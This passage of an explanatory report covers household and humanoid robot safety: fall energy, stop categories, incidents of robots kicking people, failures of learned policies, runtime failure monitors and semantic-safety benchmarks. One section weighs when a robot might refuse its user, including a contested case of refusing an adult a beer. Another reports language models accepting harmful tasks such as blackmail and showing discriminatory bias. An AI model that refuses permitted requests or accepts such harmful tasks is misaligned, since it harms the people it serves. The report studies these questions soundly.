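where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². With h at 0.7 m, a reasonable guess for a robot as tall as the G1, τ is about 0.27 seconds. A lean of 2° then becomes 20° in about 0.8 seconds, and the robot hits the floor after roughly 1.2 seconds. Without power the knees would also fold, so a real robot might crumple instead of toppling like a post.

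The energy of the fall is the robot's weight multiplied by the distance its centre of mass drops. If that distance is 0.6 m,

E = mgh = 35 × 9.81 × 0.6 ≈ 206 joules

The 206 joules is about the energy of a 25 kg bag of cement falling off a kitchen worktop. In the worked example for the chest, the tissue absorbs only about 1.6 joules before the force reaches the limit. A person under a falling robot would take only part of the fall's energy, since the floor and the robot's own structure would absorb the rest, but even 1% of that energy would be enough to exceed the limit. If the robot fell like a rigid post, the top of its head would land at about 6 m/s, or 22 km/h. NEO is lighter than the G1 but taller, so the energy of its fall would probably be similar.

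Robots have fallen on or near people at shows. A Unitree G1 fell during a martial arts performance and gave a man a bloody nose, according to Futurism's account in The Western Journal. In October 2026, Unitree's H2-X fell after a failed side flip at an event in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg, as Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports. Unitree had unveiled the H2-X the day before as a robot for security and emergency rescue.

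Cutting a robot's power immediately is called a category 0 stop. The usual alternative is a controlled stop. In a category 1 stop, the machine brings itself to rest under power before the power goes off. A humanoid could use those seconds to put down what it is holding, step away from people and kneel. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the robot could stand still and keep balancing, but it would still depend on its controller.

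Whether a controlled stop or an immediate power cut is better depends on the fault. If a finger motor overheats, a controlled stop is clearly better, because the legs and the balance controller still work. If the balance controller has failed, a controlled stop would depend on the part that is broken. Cutting power immediately at least ends the powered movement, and the robot was likely to fall anyway.

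The hardest case is a robot pressing a child against a wall. Cutting power immediately stops the push within a fraction of a second but may drop the robot onto the child. A controlled stop avoids the fall if the robot detects where the child is and moves away, but it keeps the motors running while the child is trapped. Most products have only one stop button, although a person using it would need to choose between these two stops within a second or two.

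A robot should switch off after it falls. Cutting the power is an easier choice then than while the robot is standing, because a robot on the floor can't fall over, so switching it off removes a hazard and adds almost none. In May 2026, a robot tripped during a performance at a school sports day in Xinjiang, in north-west China, then kept throwing kung-fu kicks at the performers, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

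### Falling more gently, or not at all

If a fall is unavoidable, the robot can make it less dangerous. It can bend its knees as soon as it detects it is losing balance, so that the motors absorb energy on the way down. If it lowers its centre of mass to 35 cm before it tips over, the remaining drop of about 25 cm releases 86 joules, well under half the original figure. It can also turn to fall away from people, loosen its joints before landing and tuck in its arms.

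*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and listed control methods for hardware failures and falls among the recent trends. Like a controlled stop, a controlled fall needs power and a working controller, and the controller has only about a second to act. The robot also needs clear space to land. In a narrow hallway with one person in front of it and another behind, it could hit someone by falling in either direction.

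There is no agreed test yet for how well a humanoid falls. A study group at IEEE, the engineering association, called for measurable stability criteria and tests of how robots behave in a fall (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). ISO is drafting a standard for balancing robots.

A wheeled base avoids most of the risk of falling. If it has at least three well-spaced wheels and a low centre of mass, the robot stays upright without power, so a stop button can cut the power as it does in a factory. For example, a robot on a base 50 cm wide with its centre of mass 60 cm above the floor would have to tilt about 23° before it toppled sideways. A wheeled robot can still tip over if it reaches too far with a heavy load or drives off a step, and its arms need brakes so that they don't drop a pan when the power is cut.

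A stable base tends to be heavy, but the extra mass lowers the allowed collision speed only moderately, because the person's own mass limits the reduced mass μ. The chest formula allows 0.33 m/s for a 100 kg wheeled robot, compared with 0.43 m/s for the 30 kg walker. Clamping is a bigger worry, since a heavy base can push harder before its wheels slip, and it can run over a foot.

The main drawback of an ordinary wheeled base is that it cannot climb stairs, and rugs and raised thresholds can stop it. Legs do not guarantee access either. The Tau robot that MIT Technology Review booked had trouble on the front steps. Many homes are flats with no stairs, where legs seem to add too little to justify the risk of falling.

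### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Several humanoid robots hit people in public in this period. In most cases, the video clearly shows what the robot did but gives very little evidence of why.

The best-known incident took place on 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, at an amusement park in the botanical garden in Urumqi, Xinjiang. A Unitree G1 was performing martial arts for a crowd of children when it turned and kicked a boy of about six in the abdomen. He doubled over in pain. The robot stopped at once and backed away, according to 星岛头条's Hong Kong report *机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童* (2026). The boy's parent later said he was fine, and NDTV cites Shanghai Daily as reporting no serious injury. No solid barrier separated the robot from the children, according to 中国新闻周刊.

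It is less clear who or what was controlling the robot. According to HK01's *新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地*, the parent told the Chinese newspaper Dahe Daily that the park's manager was operating it. The park hung up when Dahe Daily called. If the parent is right, the manager may have chosen each kick or may only have started a routine that then ran by itself. A subheading in Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026) attributes to engineers the view that the robot was working "as intended", but the article quotes no engineer.

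A kick like this is well outside the contact limits. According to Futurism, cited by Prada, the G1's joints can produce over 100 newton-metres of torque. At the end of a leg about 60 cm long, that is a steady push of roughly 170 N, which exceeds the 110 N clamping limit for an adult's abdomen. In a swing, speed matters more. If the foot and shin act like a 2 kg mass, the formula gives a limit of 1.6 m/s for an adult's abdomen, and a spinning kick is probably several times faster.

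The second incident happened on 7 September in Shaoxing, eastern China. An engineer started a humanoid's program, and within seconds the robot kicked the remote control out of his hand, according to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026). The engineer dodged another kick, picked up the remote and regained control. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, a Romanian report that credits Reuters for its account of the kick, confirms that he was unhurt.

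Reports of the cause conflict. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster, says the developers blamed either a feedback fault in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. Khaama Press reports that nobody had announced a cause and that the engineer was operating the robot remotely. Libero's *Robot sferra un calcio a un ingegnere durante un collaudo in Cina* describes a radio-controlled machine running preset movements. The last two accounts are compatible, since an operator can start a preset routine by remote control. The robot finished with a martial arts bow, which would fit a routine that ran to its end while the engineer stood too close. This explanation is a guess, but it would not require any fault in the robot.

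Whatever the cause, the kick exposed a weakness in the safety arrangements. If the engineer also relied on the remote to stop the robot, he lost the remote just when he needed it.

The third case is the weakest evidence of the three. Volga Store, an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, used a humanoid called Syoma as an attraction and a sort of sales assistant. In footage that spread in early September, a customer pushes the robot. Seconds later it moves towards him with what look like kicks and punches, and employees grab it and switch it off. Nobody was reported hurt, according to ENTER.CO's *Robot humanoide es empujado por un cliente y parece responder con patadas*. Some reports have identified the robot as a G1, but this is unconfirmed.

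ENTER.CO lists a fault, a preset routine, an attempt to regain balance and a human operator as possible explanations. Balance recovery seems the least likely, because a robot of this size has about a second to catch itself. It would have stepped immediately and would not have needed to keep kicking. Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026), a Slovenian report, raises the possibility of a publicity stunt because the shop published the video itself. *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (Ameesha S, 2026) reports that viewers had similar doubts and that some asked whether somebody was controlling the robot remotely. Without the robot's logs, the footage cannot show whether the robot reacted to the push at all.

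The most serious injury happened on 12 November 2025 but became widely known only in August 2026. A five-year-old girl was visiting the science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, with her kindergarten when a Unitree robot kicked her in the face. She lost four milk teeth and needed three stitches. According to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), her mother, who watched the surveillance video, says that the robot approached under a staff member's control, took two steps and spun with its leg raised while the girl stood still. By late August the girl had had five rounds of laser treatment for the scar.

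The cause is closer to being established in this case than in the others. The museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot incorrectly during what it called a training rehearsal. The family disputes part of that account and says that nobody had given them the operating logs or the operator's training records. 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) reports that the parties settled a few days after the story broke and that the museum was still putting on shows with a Unitree robot.

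At least one other robot hit someone without any sign that it had detected them. In Medellín, Colombia, on 8 October 2026, a humanoid performing a preset dance on a livestream struck the streamer Westcol on the back of the head and knocked him down. Later it kicked in the glass door of a display cabinet, possibly because of an operating error, then fell over, twitched and shut down. 快科技's *一人形机器人直播测试出意外* (2026) puts the blow down to the robot's poor awareness of its surroundings. Westcol was not seriously hurt. (The article calls the robot a G1 but gives its height as about 1.7 m, far taller than a G1, so the model is doubtful.)

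Nobody has counted the shows, so we cannot calculate an injury rate from these incidents. The number of shows is probably growing quickly. According to 中国新闻周刊, robot rental in China was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025, and forecasts put it above 10 billion in 2026. Videos of robots kicking people also spread far more widely than videos of uneventful performances.

These cases are also weak evidence about the safety of the learned policies that do housework. Most of the robots seem to have been running preset movements or following a remote control, and martial arts routines are especially dangerous near children. A cleaning robot doesn't need such movements, and it uses cameras that could detect a child.

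The robot that kicked the boy in Urumqi was a G1, the same model that Tau adapts and sends into homes. A barrier is the simplest precaution at a show, but a family cannot put one around a robot working in the kitchen. Tau can slow the arms, which mainly makes tasks take longer. The legs are harder to slow because a two-legged robot must step quickly to catch itself when somebody bumps into it, and a toddler may be standing where its foot needs to land.

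## Errors of learned robot policies

A robot that cleans on its own runs a learned policy, unlike most of the robots that kicked people at shows. Even without an attack, that policy can go wrong when the kitchen differs from those in its training data, when a small mistake grows, or when someone steps in too quickly for it to react.

### When the kitchen differs from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it meets in use. It happens throughout the day in homes, as the sun sets, a cat walks along the worktop, or somebody leaves the shopping in front of the kettle. A clean drinking glass barely shows up on camera, and a half-hidden knife can look like a spoon. Familiar objects can also affect each other in unfamiliar ways. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026)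 describes a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm touches only the lamp but can still drag the pitcher off the table.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a common test of how well VLAs handle such changes. It takes simulated tabletop tasks on which VLAs score well and changes one thing at a time, such as the camera's position, the arm's starting pose or the wording of the instruction. The test has 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026), and the official rules don't allow training on them. The table shows two of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested and a newer one from *ΔWAM* (2026).

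| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 81.5% | 61.0% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 58.4% |

Changes in lighting lower a policy's score less than one might expect. Moving the camera lowers it a lot, probably because everything then appears in a different place in the image. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because the test moves only the external camera. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's score under camera changes falls from 59.7% to 16.8%.

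Newer models have improved unevenly. ΔWAM handles almost all changes in starting pose but still does poorly when the camera or layout changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives π0.5, the successor to π0, the best overall score of 14 models, at 84.6%. The paper's own model loses less than two points when the lighting or background changes, but its score drops to 9.8% when the camera moves. This matters for a walking robot because it stops at a slightly different spot in front of the worktop each time, which changes the camera angle.

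Policies show the same sensitivity on longer chores. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, tested GR00T N1.5, a policy from Nvidia, on 16 simulated kitchen chores and kept the four that it completed in at least 12 of 20 normal runs, including washing lettuce and stacking bowls. They then ran those four 1,040 times, pairing each changed run with a normal one that was otherwise identical. Turning the external camera by up to 6° lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. Under one camera setting, four of 80 changed runs failed where the normal run had succeeded and four succeeded where it had failed, so the overall success rate did not change. A slight change of view can therefore decide whether a particular run fails even when the average stays the same.

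There is less evidence from physical robots, and the effect it shows seems smaller. In *DAM-VLA* (2026), a policy called CogACT succeeded in 65.7% of pick-and-place trials in familiar scenes and 60.0% with new backgrounds, objects and distractors. With only 80 trials, that gap could be due to chance. The tests also didn't vary the camera's position, and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that policies are usually more sensitive to the camera and to starting positions than to lighting and background.

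The fairly good scores for reworded instructions are misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on one of the four sets of tasks. When they changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero because the robot still tended to go for the soup. It had mostly learned which movement goes with which scene. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a small physical test in which one policy made the same movement whatever the instruction was, and never succeeded. A redesigned version succeeded 50% of the time, or 40% with new wording. A policy with this weakness might bring someone their usual medicine when they had asked for a different one, so Tau's ban on handling medication looks sensible.

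A policy can also react too little to people. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) describes tests in which people moved freely around two robots while a VLA controlled them. This did not affect the robots' performance as long as nobody blocked the workspace, which the paper presents as robustness. But a policy that behaves the same whether or not a person is there won't slow down for one. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) puts simulated human hands in the workspace to test whether policies avoid them.

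### How small errors grow

A policy's own errors can also cause a distribution shift. Suppose a robot's gripper closes a centimetre too far left and tips a cup over. Demonstrators rarely do this, so the training data has few examples of what to do next. The robot's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and may take it even further from the situations in the data.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a wrong action in a situation like those in the demonstrations, let H be the number of actions in the task, and let each wrong action cost 1. If the policy always recovered immediately, the expected cost would be εH. In the worst case it never recovers, so a first mistake at action t spoils all the remaining H − t + 1 actions. Adding up over every point where the first mistake could happen gives an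 expected cost of at most

ε × H + ε × (H − 1) + … + ε × 1 ≈ εH²/2

With ε at 0.001, the total cost of a 100-action task is 0.1 if the policy recovers from its errors and up to about 5 if it does not. Doubling the task to 200 actions doubles the first cost to 0.2 but roughly quadruples the second, to about 20. For a task of H actions, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the quadratic bound as min{H, εH²}, ignoring constant factors, because the cost of each action is at most one.

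In theory, the error can be worse for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some control problems the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations do not help.

These are worst cases, and in most chores a small error does less harm. A cup that the robot has nudged, for example, is usually still within reach. Developers can also record how people recover from the policy's mistakes, and Tau can do this whenever an operator takes over. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that even unlimited access to an expert cannot beat plain imitation in the worst case. Such access may still help a great deal in an ordinary kitchen.

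Even a safety correction can push a policy into unfamiliar situations. *VLSA* (2025) adds a filter that steers a robot arm around obstacles. Sometimes the filter lifts the arm to heights that are rare in the training data, where the policy may behave erratically and fail to resume its task.

The same problem exists at the level of whole chores. If clearing up a kitchen takes 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

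0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

So the robot would fail at about two clear-ups in five if the steps succeed or fail independently. The real failure rate could be higher or lower. It would be higher if testers measured the 99% from tidy starting positions, because in a real chore each step starts where the last one ended, and a plate left at an angle makes the next grasp harder. It would be lower if the robot could retry failed steps, or if the failures shared a cause. For example, if every failure happened in the one kitchen in a hundred that was too dark, the average step would still succeed 99% of the time, and 99% of whole clear-ups would succeed too.

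### How late the robot reacts

Many VLAs commit to a chunk of actions at a time, so the robot may still be acting on an old image when someone steps in front of it. *FASTER* (2026) explains that many robots also keep executing the old chunk while they compute the next one.

Suppose the robot starts planning again after every e actions, each action lasts Δt, and a new chunk arrives d actions after the image it is based on. If a child appears just after the robot has taken an image, the longest wait before the movement can change is

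delay = (e + d) × Δt

In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), π0.5 planned chunks of 50 actions lasting 20 milliseconds (ms) each. Computing a chunk took 97 ms with the paper's method, and the local network added 10 to 20 ms, so d was about 6. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) shows that e must lie between d and the chunk length minus d, here 6 to 44, to keep the robot moving without gaps. The table assumes the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and the child walks towards it at 1 m/s.

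| Actions before planning again | Longest delay | Arm travels | Child travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.24 s | 12 cm | 24 cm |
| 25 | 0.62 s | 31 cm | 62 cm |
| 44 | 1.00 s | 50 cm | 100 cm |

In the middle case, the arm and the child get 93 cm closer before the arm starts to respond, and braking then takes a little more time. They approach each other at 1.5 m/s, well above the industrial formula's limit of 0.93 m/s for a bare 4 kg arm hitting an adult's chest.

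In *FailureSpot* (2026), π0 predicts 50 actions but executes only five before it plans again. On a real robot, though, computing time sets a minimum delay, which varies with the hardware. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) measured 150 ms for π0.5 and 206 ms for SmolVLA, another VLA. A distant server can add more delay. With an extra 200 ms, d rises to about 16, and the delay in the middle row becomes 0.82 seconds. The real-time execution paper also tested an older method that averages overlapping chunks. With an extra 100 or 200 ms of delay, this method made the arm oscillate strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

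The robot could instead hold still while it computes. This removes the movement during those d actions, but it slows the work, and the robot still executes e actions before it looks again.

These delays apply only when the policy does the right thing once it has a new image. *VLA-Stem* (2026) reports substantial collision rates in several simulated tests with fixed and moving obstacles, even after extra training to avoid them. Some of the low collision rates were misleading because the robot had failed at its task before it had to deal with the moving obstacle. A separate protective stop that does not wait for the policy could react much sooner.

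### Why finishing a task is not the same as doing it safely

A robot can knock a glass off the worktop while putting every plate in the dishwasher. Most tests would still count this as a success because they check only where the plates end up.

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, check the whole movement, 20 times a second. They write each safety rule in a logic that describes the order of events. For example, the rule for holding things is

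□ (grasped → (stable grasp U released))

The symbol □ means "always" and U means "until", so the rule is that whenever the robot has grasped an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot lets go. Other rules cover collisions, spills, touching clean dishes after raw food, and reaching into a drawer that is only half open. Huang and colleagues tested five policies on 50 simulated kitchen tasks and seven on 40 simpler tabletop tasks, with 50 runs per task.

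In the kitchen, each policy broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its runs. The rate rose from 12% for tasks with a single skill to 60% for the longest ones. On the tabletop, the rate ranged from 3% to 27%. Each time a rule applied, the policies were 1.7 to 7 times as likely to break it in failed runs as in successful ones. But when the robot was plating or serving food, successful runs had a higher violation rate than the average run, which suggests that some of them reached the goal through unsafe contact.

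Some of the policies' recorded violations could be errors in the checking, so Huang and colleagues applied the same rules to demonstrations by people. In the kitchen, people broke 0.73% of the rules that applied, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A reviewer checked all 81 violations the software found in the human demonstrations, across both sets of tasks, and agreed with every one. The comparison somewhat favors people because it includes only successful demonstrations, but that alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

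Greater skill seems to make robot policies safer, but on harder tasks it may help mainly by reducing fumbling. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of GR00T N1.5 that differed only in their training. The success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, but the policies still broke a rule about five times in every 100 situations where one applied. The best version committed about a quarter fewer violations overall because it got into fewer situations where something could go wrong. On the tabletop, however, the more successful policies were clearly safer.

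Telling the robot to be careful did little good. In an exploratory test, a short instruction to put safety before success cut the success rate from 43.9% to 26.4%, while the share of runs with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 69.4%. A longer list of precautions reduced success to 6.9% and violations to 65.1%. (The starting rates differ from those in the main comparison, so only the changes are informative.)

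Many violations in SafeManip are minor, and none is an injury, because the simulated kitchens have no people in them. The software also reads the exact position of every object from the simulator, while a real robot would have to estimate it from cameras and touch.

### Detecting a failure in time

Because policies will sometimes fail, developers add a runtime monitor, a program that raises an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares the signals a monitor can use. The monitor can check whether the camera images differ from those in successful runs, or whether the policy's planned actions are inconsistent. It can also use a second vision-language model to assess progress, which took about half a second per check in the paper's tests. Reading the policy's internal activations, the numbers its network computes to produce an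 action, took well under a millisecond.

One monitor uses the policy's activations to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds the expected amount by more than a threshold. For example, if a task normally takes 40 seconds, about half should remain after 20 seconds, so an estimate of 80% means the robot is behind schedule.

To set the threshold, developers often use conformal prediction. They apply the monitor to successful runs and choose a threshold that only a small share, say 5%, would cross. *SAFE* (2025) does this with a monitor that reads activations. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, an assumption that *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states explicitly. Distribution shift breaks that assumption, so the guarantee is weakest in unfamiliar kitchens, where a family would most need it.

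The table shows the share of failed runs that three monitors had caught by each point in a simulated run, with false alarms on 5% of successful runs.

| Monitor | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, version with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Second model, after extra training | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

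Even the best of these missed more than a quarter of failures altogether. Results on a physical arm were weaker. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often the monitor scored a moment after a failure higher than a normal moment, where 50% is chance. Their probe averaged 78% over six tasks but only 26% for pouring coffee beans, perhaps because a few spilled beans hardly change the image. The figures for individual tasks are unreliable because each task had 20 runs, and the same probe reached 84% on the beans when that task was left out of its training.

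Monitors are also poor at identifying the type of failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a monitor on a real robot identified the type correctly about 55% of the time for tasks in its training data. On new tasks, its accuracy was between 13% and 22%, compared with 20% for guessing.

An alarm is useful only if the robot can still do something about the failure. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the simulator's state throughout each run so they could go back and try different responses. Of 66 failures by OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 had any point from which letting the policy continue would probably have succeeded. A scripted recovery, in which the robot froze, put down whatever it was holding and backed away, raised the number to 33. For a deliberately weakened version of the policy,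 though, the same script did more harm than good. Where letting the policy continue could have worked, the alarms usually came after the last point at which it still could.

False alarms also waste time. A simple monitor caught 88% of the failures in that test, but typically more than halfway through the run. If 14 of every 100 runs fail, roughly the rate in that test, stopping the failures it catches saves only about as much time in total as one reset of the whole task takes. Each false alarm wastes slightly more time than one reset, because the robot has to restart a task it would have finished. Stopping runs therefore saves time overall only if the monitor interrupts fewer than about 1% of the successful ones. It interrupted 7.25%, and a monitor modelled on SAFE, set to allow 5%, interrupted 26.5%.

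This calculation counts only time and resets. Every failure in the study was a run that timed out, and none hurt anyone. If an early stop also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the break-even rate would be about 11%, and the simple monitor would be worth using. For a robot carrying hot soup past a child, even more false alarms would be acceptable, provided the alarm came before the spill.

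The right response to an alarm depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby. If it has lost its grip on a sock, it can try again. If it abandons a task while carrying a full pan, it must still put the load down safely, as Tsai and colleagues point out. Freezing with the pan in the air might be the best choice if a child has just run underneath, but it might be the worst if the grip is slipping. A remote operator can decide if one is watching and has a second or two to do so.

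Even a progress monitor that warns early will miss some dangerous actions. If a robot smoothly puts a metal bowl in the microwave and switches it on, the task is on schedule, so the monitor raises no alarm.

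## Judging which household actions are harmful

Semantic safety means avoiding actions that are harmful because of their context, even if the movement itself is harmless. For example, a metal bowl in a running microwave is dangerous however gently a robot put it there. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives other examples: a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove, and it must keep a wine glass upright while carrying it. There are too many such rules to list in full.

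Some household actions are harmful even when a robot stays within its limits on force and speed. A robot can pour bleach and then ammonia into a bucket slowly and without a splash, and the mixture will still give off toxic gas. It can also leave a pan of boiling water on the hob with the handle over the edge, and a toddler may pull it down ten minutes later, when the robot is in another room.

### What the robot has to work out

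Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose robots into three groups. *Contextual hazards* depend on the wider situation as well as on where the robot is and how it moves. *Misalignment* is behaviour that violates the values of the people affected or of society, even though the user meant well. *Adversarial actors* are people who misuse a robot or exploit its weaknesses.

Most harmful actions in the home don't require an adversary. An uncut blueberry is safe for most adults but could choke a one-year-old, so the robot has to know who will eat it. People also leave much of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks for a clean kitchen expects the robot to know not to mix the two strongest cleaners under the sink. Some consequences, such as how soon a pan of onions will burn, are hard to predict even for a robot that knows the relevant safety rule.

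For physical safety, engineers can often define a set U of unsafe states and require that the state x(t) of the robot and its surroundings never enters it:

x(t) ∉ U for all t

U might contain every state in which the arm moves faster than 0.5 m/s within 30 cm of a person. Positions and speeds alone are not enough to express the blueberry rule, because the state would also have to include the age of the person at the table. The rule about pan handles would need a forecast of where a toddler will go.

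Sinha and colleagues see physical and semantic safety as two ends of a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, judging whether an action is harmful depends more on context, and more time passes between the robot's mistake and the injury. That delay makes a protective stop useless, because the robot has finished the action before anyone is in danger.

The robot also needs to remember what it did earlier. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that wipes up wet paint with a dark cloth and has to stop partway through rinsing it. Later, somebody asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and a record that it was washed would not prove that the paint is gone. A chopping board that has held raw chicken poses the same problem, with worse consequences.

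### Whose wishes count

A robot that could foresee every consequence would still have to decide whose wishes to follow. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) lists cases in which a robot might be right to disobey. In one, a robot guide dog stays put when its blind owner tells it to go, because walking on is unsafe. This case is easy, since the owner also wants to avoid an accident. In another, a nurse robot ignores a patient's request for water because another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. This case is fairly easy too, because the second patient's need is much more urgent.

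A third case is much harder to judge. A homeowner asks for a beer, and the robot refuses because he is an alcoholic. Adults are normally free to take risks with their own health, and he could walk to the fridge himself. Refusing seems easier to justify if he told the robot last week not to bring him alcohol, or if he has just taken sedatives.

A reasonable starting point is to give the most weight to the wishes of whoever bears the consequences. A guest with a nut allergy should decide what she eats, even if the owner says a little won't hurt. The owner can decide where the furniture goes. A young child can ask for juice but cannot give the robot permission to leave the stove on. A grandfather who needs care but can still make his own decisions should be able to have the robot open the garden door, even if the daughter who pays for the robot would rather he stayed in.

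This principle does not settle cases where the robot does not know whether the grandfather understands the risk, or even who is speaking. The maker therefore has to choose defaults, and the person who sets up the robot will probably have more influence over them than the person it looks after.

Robots could also treat people unequally without anyone having asked for it. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested for this in text, with no robot. (A journal version followed in 2025.) They gave two language models an unfinished sentence about a robot's decision, such as how dirty it expects a room to be. They then measured the probability of each possible ending while changing only the description of the person. In this set-up, the robot takes the most probable option:

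choice = the option a that maximises p(a | instruction)

GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of at least 80% to a room being dirty if its occupant was a teenager or a person with ADHD. It did the same when the occupant was described with a word that many Romani people consider a slur, but not with the word "Romani". The other model, Mistral 7B, assigned a probability of at least 70% to "high" when rating the security risk of Palestinian, Muslim or Middle-Eastern people. When GPT-3.5 had to choose who should cook dinner, it almost always chose a non-disabled person over a disabled person, whatever the disability.

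In a second test, Azeem and colleagues asked models to rate 31 harmful tasks, including blackmail, theft and taking away someone's mobility aid. They counted a model as unsafe if it accepted even one, and every model failed. That standard suits a machine that could take a wheelchair from its user, but it does not distinguish a model that accepts one harmful task from one that accepts them all. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are also several generations old, and the unfinished sentences gave them little information except the person's identity. The results are better evidence of what robot makers should test for than of how current models behave.

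### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV tests

Developers can place a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language, in the model's prompt so that the model checks instructions against it. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated such rules largely automatically.

The researchers began with photographs from robots and people doing everyday tasks. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edited the photograph to match. The vision-language model then wrote instructions with good, neutral and bad outcomes for the new scene, and rules to prevent the bad ones. The researchers produced a second set of situations from hospital injury reports. To improve a rule, a language model generated a situation in which the rule would give the wrong answer, then rewrote the rule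 to cover it.

This process also produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which uses text and images. It contains nearly 3 million instructions, but all except 2,273 are for training, and people labelled only 1,140. The score is how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. Rewriting the rules in one constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the best constitution reached 84.3%. Some of the remaining disagreements may be matters of taste, because "undesirable" covers more than injury.

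Short constitutions leave more to the model's own judgement, while long, detailed ones hold up better if someone has tampered with the model. Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend one constitution for everybody, because laws and customs differ. They value written rules partly because people can read and change them, so a family could also add its own.

A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, shows that models do worse as the questions get closer to what a robot has to do. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on written scenarios, AI-generated videos and images. The three leading models were right 92.3% of the time on average when they read a scene and picked the most likely of four kinds of injury. When they had to judge whether a proposed action would remove, reduce or increase the risk, the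 top score was 74%. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate.

The models did worst when they had to apply the limits of a particular robot body. For example, a model might be told that each arm can lift 10 kg and asked to point to the objects the robot can safely pick up. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers broke the stated limit.

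When Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, it was off by 0.75 seconds on average, which is longer than the roughly 0.43 seconds a cup takes to fall from a 90 cm worktop.

These models are more than a year old. According to *ARC* (2026), a paper on robot governance, Google DeepMind introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026.

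### Harm rates when the model moves the arm

Correctly answering a question about a hot pan is easier than carrying the pan safely past a child, so RoboRisk, a benchmark from November 2026, has a language model choose a robot arm's actions step by step from camera images. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 92 tasks in simulation and 13 for a physical arm. In some, the request itself is harmful, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water. In others, the request is fine but the obvious way to carry it out is dangerous, such as moving a full cup to its coaster when a laptop lies between them. A hazard can also appear partway through a task, as when a cat jumps into the laundry basket while the robot is lifting the dumbbell it was told to put there. Other tasks require the robot to remember an earlier event, such as a pan having just been on the heat.

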